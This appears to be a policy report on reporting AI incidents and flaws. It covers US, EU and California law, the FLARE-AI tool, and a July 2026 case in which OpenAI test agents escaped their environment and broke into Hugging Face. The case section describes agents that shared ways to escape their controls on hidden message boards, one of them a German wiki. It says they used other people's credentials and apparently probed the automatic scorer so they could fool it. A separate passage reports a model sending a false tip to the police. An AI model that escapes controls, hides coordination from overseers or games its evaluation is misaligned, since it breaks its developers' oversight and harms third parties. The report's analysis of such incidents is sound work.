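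Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows why an inbound channel is useful and where it would fail. In July 2026 one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Hoefer recounts that Anthropic noticed about two months later, in late September, and told the police in early October, and that the police criticised the delay. If the tip had identified its sender as an Anthropic model, an officer could have contacted the company within a day. Without that information, the officer had no reason to look for an AI company's inbox. For this channel to work, agents would need to identify themselves when they contact people.

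Anthropic took roughly two months to discover the tip and then perhaps a couple of weeks to tell the police. A three-day reporting deadline would have affected only the second delay, because the three days would not have started until late September. Better monitoring is the obvious remedy for the first delay, and the guidance asks for it.

Hoefer argues that near-misses should be reported too, because a collection of them can reveal which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. People in many safety fields learn this way, and it does less harm than waiting for accidents. But a candid report sets out what engineers knew and when, which would help anyone suing the company. Companies that expect their reports to be used in court will therefore write shorter ones.

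NIST is still studying how such sharing should work. More than 400 people attended its workshop on incident management in May 2026, and its November report lists information sharing and clearer responsibilities among the areas for future work (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)). Michael may therefore have to choose a process before NIST has worked out what a good one looks like.

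### Reports from hospitals and banks

On 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fear of legal consequences (The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026)). EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) lists banking, energy and emergency services as the sectors concerned. The reports would cover attacks that criminals or governments carry out with AI, so they would resemble the threat intelligence that Microsoft gave OpenAI in 2024.

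The 2015 Act removes part of that fear. If an attacker breaks into a bank, the details are threat indicators whether he used an AI model or wrote the code himself. The task force was discussing the problem a month before the Act was due to expire (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Renewing the Act would be a simpler first step than designing a new promise of protection.

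The Act wouldn't remove all the fear. It protects the bank from lawsuits over sharing the information, but customers can still sue over the weak security that let the attacker in. A bank's lawyers may therefore advise it to report as little as possible. Broader immunity would encourage fuller reports, but it would also reduce customers' chances of compensation and could protect banks that had neglected basic precautions.

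### The missing agency

CISA has spent years building relationships with the operators that the task force wants to hear from, yet it has been absent from public discussions of the group. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with those operators on AI security. Geller had raised the same concern in an earlier article, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), within days of the task force's creation.

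CISA still takes part in federal AI work. It helped write the October guidance, and Andersen insisted after the June order that the agency was ready for a leading role. But it has lost more than a thousand staff, including many experts in AI security. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that CISA had already taken a secondary role in the response to AI models with strong hacking abilities, which one of its sources blamed on a lack of resources and leadership. Adding CISA to the task force would bring in useful contacts but wouldn't replace the staff it has lost.

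Under the 2015 Act, a company that shares indicators with the federal government generally gets full protection from lawsuits only if it sends them through the Department of Homeland Security's system, which CISA runs. The president may designate another agency to run a second protected system, but not the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. AI companies and banks that report attacks directly to Michael's office there may therefore lose that protection. Michael could avoid this by having CISA receive the reports and forward them to him.

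## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and data. Hugging Face removed the intruder, told law enforcement and published a notice without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI had the records that would have shown this, but it didn't connect them to Hugging Face until a week after the intrusion ended.

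### Who told whom

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published dated accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the first public notice. The company later released a longer timeline, and Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI (2026) accepted responsibility in a post that it updated twice, then published a full technical report in August. Dubach tracked the corrections in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

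| Date in 2026 | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in Artifactory, software in its test environment, to the maker, JFrog | OpenAI |
| 9 July | The earliest agent activity that Hugging Face later recovered, on another company's infrastructure | Schneier |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face until it cuts off their access | Dubach |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face tells law enforcement and brings in forensic specialists | Hugging Face |
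| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, with the model unknown | Hugging Face |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer | OpenAI |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to the hacking test | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and their evidence matches | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models as the source | OpenAI |
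| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline | Dubach |
| 28 July | OpenAI reports that its models also used accounts on other services | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Hugging Face corrects its description of third parties | Dubach |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | OpenAI |

### A report with nobody to send it to

The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that alerts had taken longer to reach responders on weekends.

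In its post of 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens, gave an email address for security concerns and promised to contact affected parties directly. But it couldn't contact the company whose model had attacked it, because it didn't know which company that was. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the more than 17,000 actions in its log, but the log didn't identify the model. It considered two explanations, a jailbroken commercial model and an unrestricted open-weight one. The attack actually came from models whose developer had reduced their safeguards for a test.

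Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wrote after the attribution that the company had suspected a leading AI lab because the agent was so sophisticated (quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). Even if Hugging Face had strongly suspected this, it would still have had several labs to ask.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work because the log contained real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's. Hugging Face then switched to an open-weight model on its own computers, which also kept the credentials in the log inside the company.

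### How OpenAI recognised its own models

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. At that point, neither company realised that each held part of the evidence.

The alert at OpenAI two days later concerned an attack by agents on OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says that attack played no part in the events at Hugging Face, but without it, the company might have continued to treat the Hugging Face intrusion as another organization's problem.

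On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had kept in an account on an outside storage service. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, but it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. These three matches made a coincidence very unlikely. A shared credential alone would have been weaker evidence, because several intruders can obtain the same leaked password. It is unclear when Hugging Face found the hostname, or whether the name itself pointed to OpenAI.

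OpenAI wrote in a post the next day that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally." This was true of the alert, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August, OpenAI said plainly that it hadn't connected the two until it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials.

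### Reuters' version and OpenAI's

A few days after OpenAI's announcement, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gave a less flattering account. Its sources said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's post, and that staff found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. One source said Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were.

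OpenAI's August report supports the main claim by dating the discovery to 20 July. The clearest disagreement is over first contact. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and three other people told Reuters that the companies first communicated about the hack on or around 20 July, three days later than OpenAI says. Willison's notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* list OpenAI's first approach under 16 July. Wolf may have meant the first conversation about OpenAI's responsibility, and he may never have heard about a customer's routine question. Reuters also described a single agent, whereas hundreds took part. OpenAI may have had either discrepancy in mind, or something else.

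The date of any notice to the FBI is still uncertain. Hugging Face's post mentions only "law enforcement agencies", so the company had told at least one agency by 16 July. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters couldn't establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation.

It is less clear how much OpenAI's staff knew before the intrusion. Three of Reuters' sources described notes in which an agent explained how to escape OpenAI's controls. OpenAI's report confirms that agents were exchanging such information on an improvised message board. In late May, one internal team saw activity on the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using the board during the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents' activity knocked out Artifactory a week later, and OpenAI says the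 leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or understand its significance.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Its staff had discovered the problem and begun analysing it, but the information didn't reach the people who could act on it. Even a perfect reporting channel between companies wouldn't have helped at that point, because OpenAI hadn't yet recognised it had anything to report.

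Agents had also used leaked Hugging Face tokens in May, in one case to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, but a warning about the tokens in May could have put the two security teams in touch more than six weeks before they needed each other's help.

### Which channels carried the news

The two companies worked out who was responsible by contacting each other directly. Hugging Face's public post prompted the first contact, and credentials that OpenAI found after an alert about a different attack prompted the second. OpenAI says the companies worked this out themselves, so law enforcement doesn't appear to have told them. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, whom it didn't name, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike, among others, to check its findings.

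Ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) also worked for the software flaws. OpenAI reported the first Artifactory flaw to JFrog one day after opening its internal investigation into the outage. It later reported others, including one that the agents had used to reach the internet. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, describes the work, and Willison (2026) found eight CVE identifiers credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes. Artifactory had a known maker with an obvious interest in fixing it. But the first report could not have stopped the intrusion, because the agents went on to find another flaw.

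CERT/CC, CISA, the Frontier Model Forum and the ISACs had no visible part in the notifications. Someone may still have told them, because warnings sent through CISA or the Forum can stay confidential. OpenAI could have warned the Forum's other members, although Hugging Face isn't one of them.

On 28 July, Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA CISO Community Releases Emergency Guidance* (2026) announced a briefing to warn defenders more widely about the incident. The Alliance, an industry association, produced the briefing with help from executives at FIRST and other organisations and from more than 50 security leaders. Hugging Face also contributed, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which relays that the company had rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure. The briefing gave other companies practical advice only a week after OpenAI's attribution, but it came too late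 to help identify the source.

### Telling the other services

The agents also used other people's accounts. On 28 July, OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services in the Hugging Face incident, plus a few more in other tests. The agents used one of the four as a relay and one for storage, and only read data from the other two. OpenAI did not name the services but said it would "continue to notify service owners directly".

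Logs on both sides helped to find these third parties. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' records from the outside computer the agents were using as a base. OpenAI found the storage account by tracing a file its agents had left there, and Hugging Face had found the same account separately. OpenAI's August report calls the storage provider only "Organization 1".

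The involvement of the cloud company Modal Labs became public when its technology chief, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters on 28 July that agents had broken into a customer's assets on its service. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) confirmed this with him and called Modal the second company that the agents had hacked. Modal disputes that description in *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, because the agents had entered an application that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet and had not got past Modal's own defences. Hugging Face added a clarification to its timeline.

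Hugging Face's correction of 30 July clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's hacking test, which was based on their public benchmark. An unknown third party had set up the application on Modal and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a related benchmark. Modal presumably knows whose account it was, but it isn't public who told Modal about the break-in or whether anyone told the customer.

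This shows a weakness in notifying only the owner of a service. The owner can secure the account, but the person whose credentials leaked also needs to know, because they may have used them elsewhere. A developer usually can't identify that person from a stolen token, so it has to rely on the service to tell them.

### Who examined the event

OpenAI asked METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, for an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, four more than planned, because OpenAI invited them back when they raised questions about the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public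 information, but the researchers say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it.

Wijk and colleagues' findings show why the developer's records matter. Hugging Face had inferred from the agents' actions that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues could read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and concluded that the agents already had a way to generate the answers. The agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face couldn't have learned that from its own systems.

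The assessment can't determine when OpenAI should have known. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week of that period. The assessment covered neither OpenAI's own investigation nor the attack on OpenAI's systems that triggered the alert of 19 July. Forlini (2026) also noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the prompt it had given the agents.

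*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports criticism of these limits from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. He said groups like METR depend on OpenAI for access and want to stay in its "good graces". The researchers acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. METR has separately called for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

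State officials can investigate a company without its invitation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. These officials could ask about the weeks before and after the period that METR and Redwood examined.

### When the victim can't name the source

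A victim can report an AI incident only to parties it can identify, and Hugging Face could not tell that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI held the decisive logs but had no reason to search them for Hugging Face's attacker. The public post was the only message that could reach a company nobody had identified. After reading it, OpenAI checked whether it was a victim. A developer that reads about an attack by unidentified AI agents should check both whether it is a victim and whether the agents are its own.

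An AI developer needs specific details to search for when checking whether its own agent carried out an attack. After the attack on PyTorch users, PyTorch's maintainers published the addresses and file hash involved. In its first post, Hugging Face said it had extracted similar indicators but didn't list them. It had good reasons to be careful, since the attacker might have been a criminal who would read the list and change his methods. But it could have sent a short list privately to the few developers capable of building such agents. The storage account and the server's hostname would have been enough for OpenAI to search with, so Hugging Face wouldn't have had to hand over the credentials in its log. When the companies compared such details on 20 July, they found the connection the same day.

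Private lists would have drawbacks. Developers would receive many irrelevant lists, and a developer that found a match would have to report evidence against itself. OpenAI went public within a day of finding the evidence, but another company might take longer or stay silent.

Requiring AI agents to identify themselves would help in some cases but probably not in this one, because the agents worked through other people's accounts and computers, and the traffic reaching Hugging Face came from those. The developer's own monitoring can catch such activity before it reaches the target. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used hindsight from this incident to improve the monitors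 for its review. If the system now in use has the same improvements, the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

A second case shows that even an obvious clue to the developer's identity may not lead to prompt disclosure. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as another message board. The wiki's moderators began deleting the pages in June. Independent researchers later counted more than 15,000 edits by the agents and found that roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Anyone can choose such a name, so the names weren't proof of who ran the accounts, but the moderators would have known from them which company to ask.

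According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Nolan also cites unnamed employees who said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. EU law requires some developers to report serious incidents to the European Commission. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report had arrived.

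## Reporting required by law in the European Union and California

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act and California's SB 53 now require some companies to report certain problems to a public body. The European Commission, which OpenAI told about its agents' edits to a German wiki, can fine AI companies for failing to report, while CERT/CC and the Frontier Model Forum can only ask them to. The legal duty falls mainly on the company and usually begins after an attack or some harm. If an outside researcher finds a jailbreak that nobody has exploited, the researcher may report it to several public bodies, but generally no one is required to.

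### Reports within 24 hours

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell digital products in the EU have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, the manufacturer files on an online platform, which delivers the report to a national CSIRT and to ENISA at the same time.

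The reports come in stages. PyTorch's maintainers learned of a malicious package at about 16:40 on Friday 30 December. The maker of a commercial product in the same position would have to send an early warning by 16:40 on Saturday and a fuller notification by 16:40 on Monday. A final report on a severe incident is due a month after the fuller notification. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The manufacturer must also warn affected users.

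The Act can spread word of a flaw well before a fix exists, unlike ordinary coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The CSIRT that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional cases it may wait, on security grounds that the European Commission specified in December 2025. One example the Act gives is a coordinated disclosure already under way. Waiting limits the risk of leaks, but at least one attacker already knows about an exploited flaw, so secrecy protects customers less than it would if only the finder knew.

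A manufacturer that doesn't report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the Act, including the requirement to run a CVD process, applies only from 11 December 2027.

### Apps, websites and open models

Whether the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers an AI product depends partly on how people reach it. The Act applies to hardware, to software, and to remote processing that the manufacturer designs and the product needs to work. Its recitals give the example of a mobile app that depends on its developer's own online service, so the model behind a chatbot's phone app seems to be covered. A chatbot that people can use only through a website probably isn't, because the recitals exclude websites that don't support a hardware or software product. Since the big developers offer both apps and websites, a flaw in their models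 could fall under the Act through the app.

A start-up that builds an app on another company's model has to report exploited flaws in its app. But the hosted model isn't part of the start-up's product, because the recitals exclude cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The companies' own reporting channels have the same gap.

Open-source software falls outside the Act unless somebody supplies it commercially, though foundations that support such software have lighter duties. It isn't clear how this applies to an open-weight model, because the Act defines software as computer code and a file of weights is mostly numbers. The Act plainly covers chips like those LeftoverLocals affected, but a maker would have nothing to report unless somebody had attacked the chips.

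Purely online services come under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which requires medium-sized and larger cloud providers to report significant incidents but not every flaw.

### A coordinator in each country

Article 15 of the Cyber Resilience Act also lets anyone notify a CSIRT or ENISA of any vulnerability in a covered product, as well as threats, incidents and near misses. If an outsider reports that attackers are exploiting a flaw, the CSIRT must promptly inform the manufacturer. That notice could start the manufacturer's 24-hour reporting deadline, which would give the outsider more influence than emailing the manufacturer and getting no reply.

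NIS2 also provides help with flaws that have not been exploited. Article 12 requires each member state to name one CSIRT as coordinator for vulnerability disclosure. Either the finder or the vendor can ask this team to act as a trusted intermediary. The team identifies the right contacts, helps the finder, negotiates the disclosure date and manages flaws that affect several companies. Finders can ask to report anonymously.

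This is close to what CERT/CC does, but with a legal mandate in every EU country. Article 12 also covers online services, so it matters less whether a product is an app or a website. A researcher whose jailbreak works on models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI could ask one coordinator to approach all three. The coordinator might object that a jailbreak isn't a vulnerability, but the researcher would have a better argument under EU law than under American law. EU law defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and its definition of a cyber threat includes harm to "other persons" as well as to computers and their users.

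Article 12 gives the coordinator no power to make a company reply or fix anything. The service will also vary in quality between countries, because each must write the directive into its own law and pay for the staff. Ireland's team may be especially busy, since several large American technology companies have their European headquarters there. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* page lists an emergency email address for compulsory reports, but the team accepts reports by email only when ENISA has declared the platform offline.

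### The AI Act's two duties

The AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use for hiring or credit decisions, and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened. The deadline is normally 15 days, but it is ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents also include serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination against older applicants by a hiring model could therefore qualify, although it fits none of the US federal definitions. An outside company that uses the model must also report any serious incident it identifies to both the provider and the authorities.

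The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) described the reporting duty as an early warning system, and the Commission then expected it to apply from August 2026. The EU has since amended the Act through a law published in its Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for those built into products from 2 August 2028, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. The reporting duty should have little practical effect until those rules apply.

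The amendments also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the system and receive its incident reports, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A start-up that builds a similar system on another company's model would normally report to a national authority, so two incidents with the same cause could be reported to different offices.

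Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. The AI Office has had formal enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

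A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A first report is due within two days of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of other serious harm. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

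The Code also covers reports from outsiders. Signatories are supposed to look for signs of serious incidents in the press, on social media and in research papers. They should also help users, businesses that build on their models and other third parties report such incidents, either to the company or to the authorities, by telling them which channels exist. This helps someone who has seen harm much more than someone who has found a jailbreak that nobody has exploited, because it concerns serious incidents and sets no deadline for replying. Elsewhere the Code suggests anonymous reporting channels and bug bounties as ways to monitor a released model, but a company can choose other methods.

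OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required a report in that case but may not require one in future cases. This is plausible under the Act's definition of a serious incident. If agents escaped a test and moved through another company's systems without seriously harming anyone, the event would be hard to classify as a serious incident, even though it would be an excellent warning.

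### What California counts as critical

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is ten times the EU's figure. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
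- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to elicit such deception doesn't count.

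The first item would not require a developer to report the theft of a model's weights until somebody was hurt, even if the model were the most capable in the world.

The developer must report an incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but only from developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

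Members of the public can also report through the portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The law requires the form to cover the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies as critical, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. Most outsiders will struggle with the last two. For example, a hospital might know that an AI agent had disrupted its equipment but not whose agent it was. Hugging Face likewise didn't know whose agent it was dealing with in July. Cal OES must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public.

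The state concluded that the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened in the law's first year, did not meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). There is no sign that anyone was injured or that the damage came near $1 billion. The fourth category is more debatable because OpenAI's agents did get around the company's controls, but the state would also have needed to find that they deceived OpenAI and that the risk of catastrophe was materially greater.

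In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. LAist describes the order as reviving parts of a stricter bill he vetoed two years earlier (*Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

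### An unexploited jailbreak

In one hypothetical case, a researcher has a prompt that extracts biological weapon instructions from three companies' models. She has told OpenAI, and as far as anyone knows, nobody else has used the method.

| Law | Must OpenAI report it now? | What could create a duty | Where the researcher can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | An attacker exploits it, if a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability | A national CSIRT or ENISA |
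| NIS2 | No | A significant incident at a covered service | The national coordinator |
| AI Act | No | Serious harm linked to the model | The company or the AI Office |
| SB 53 | No | Harm on a catastrophic scale | Cal OES, but its form is for incidents |

The Cyber Resilience Act most directly addresses whether a researcher's own tests trigger a duty to report. Article 3 calls a vulnerability "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The recitals add that flaws found through good-faith testing should not have to be reported. The researcher's tests therefore don't trigger the duty, however dangerous the output.

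The jailbreak could still have indirect legal effects. Signatories of the EU's Code must update the model report they give the AI Office if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. A method that reliably defeats the biology safeguards might well meet that test. In California, a frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, so OpenAI would have to be careful about praising safeguards it knew had failed. But in both cases, OpenAI is the first to judge how serious the jailbreak is, and the researcher has no right to see or appeal that judgement.

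When a frontier developer releases a new model, California's SB 53 requires it to publish a way for people to communicate with it, but the law doesn't require anyone to reply.

Suppose a criminal later uses the jailbreak to obtain instructions but is arrested before he makes anything. The Cyber Resilience Act might then require a report within 24 hours, if lawyers agreed that the jailbreak was a vulnerability and that he had exploited it in a system without permission. The AI Act and SB 53 would probably still not require a report, because no serious harm had occurred, even though both deal with weapons more than the Cyber Resilience Act does.

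### What a duty adds

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with compulsory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

The main argument for requiring reports by law is that companies leave out embarrassing information when reporting is voluntary. They have also promised little. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for AI regulation, found no published framework at Google DeepMind for reporting serious incidents. In its safety policy, the company said only that it would "aim to share" relevant information with governments if a model posed a serious, unmitigated risk to the public.

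Little public evidence so far shows that the new duties have brought in reports that voluntary schemes would have missed. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but it also disclosed the incident publicly. The wiki case is more likely to be such a report, but without the date of OpenAI's report, outsiders can't know whether the law or press coverage prompted it.

The Forum makes the opposing argument that reporting duties discourage companies from sharing information. This objection is weak against the three laws as they stand, because OpenAI can send Google an unexploited jailbreak without creating a duty under any of them. It would be stronger if lawmakers extended the duties to near misses. To make reporting less frightening, California exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Neither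 measure would necessarily keep a report out of a lawsuit.

A more serious problem is that the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an issue or discovers it. A company that investigates every outside report will learn of more incidents, and have to report more of them to regulators, than one that sends automated replies. Regulators could reduce the incentive to ignore outside reports by asking when the first credible outside warning reached the company, as well as when its lawyers decided that the warning had started the deadline.

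The risk of recipients being flooded with reports comes mainly from voluntary reporting. Few events will meet California's definition, and attackers exploit only a small share of known vulnerabilities. But anyone may send the EU's CSIRTs any vulnerability in a covered product, and AI has made plausible reports easy to write. The Cyber Resilience Act lets the CSIRTs deal with compulsory reports first, which is a sensible way to protect them from overload, though reports from outside finders then have to wait. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the choices California officials make now about how to sort incident information will shape the state's system for years.

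The EU may at first receive fewer reports than the law requires. In a 2026 survey by the Linux Foundation and its security project OpenSSF, 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026). Greenbone sells security software and has an interest in alarming producers, but it didn't conduct the survey.

The reporting platform was running by mid-September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*), but public figures on its use are still lacking. California must produce an anonymised summary every year, starting in January 2027. The summary can leave out incidents that Cal OES has not reviewed, including those reported by the public.

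## FLARE-AI: one report sent to many recipients

A researcher who finds the same flaw in several companies' AI systems can report it to each company, to CERT/CC, to a national CSIRT or to a public database. Nearly all of them have their own forms and rules, and she can't rely on any of them to tell the others. FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt to connect these channels through one web form, where the researcher chooses who should receive the report. When its makers released it on 1 July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

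### The 2025 proposals

In March 2025 Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT, and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which argues that AI companies need outsiders to find flaws and that outsiders need better ways to report them. The 34 authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the institute that houses CERT/CC, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which run bounty platforms and would gain if more companies set up reporting programmes, also took part.

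*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarises the paper's three proposals. One is a standard report that describes the flaw, the system, the time, the policy it violates and how to reproduce it. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the finder should also give statistics on how often the bad answer appears. These would help when a finder and a vendor disagree about how often an attack works.

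The paper also asks AI companies to run disclosure programmes that cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security. A company would promise not to take legal action against a researcher unless it had evidence that she had broken its rules for testing. *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), adds that researchers should also be protected from punitive account bans. This is more generous than Anthropic's current promise.

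The most ambitious proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, such as model developers, hosting sites and the makers of apps built on the model. For a sensitive flaw, the center would decide how long to wait before telling the public and handle companies' requests for more time. CERT/CC did much of this for the jailbreaks that affected eight chatbots, but the proposed center would also take reports of bias and other flaws outside CERT/CC's scope.

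Hundreds of participants had already tested some of these ideas at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, using a version of the coordinated flaw disclosure that Cattell and colleagues had proposed. Longpre and colleagues report that participants received a model card, wrote reports with statistical evidence, and could take disputes to an independent panel. The trial showed that the procedure can work at an organised event, but it is weaker evidence that the procedure would work with a company that never agreed to take part.

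FLARE-AI implements the standard report and one part of the center's job, passing reports on. It can't protect a finder from a lawsuit, and it has no staff to negotiate a publication date.

### A survey of twelve reporting systems

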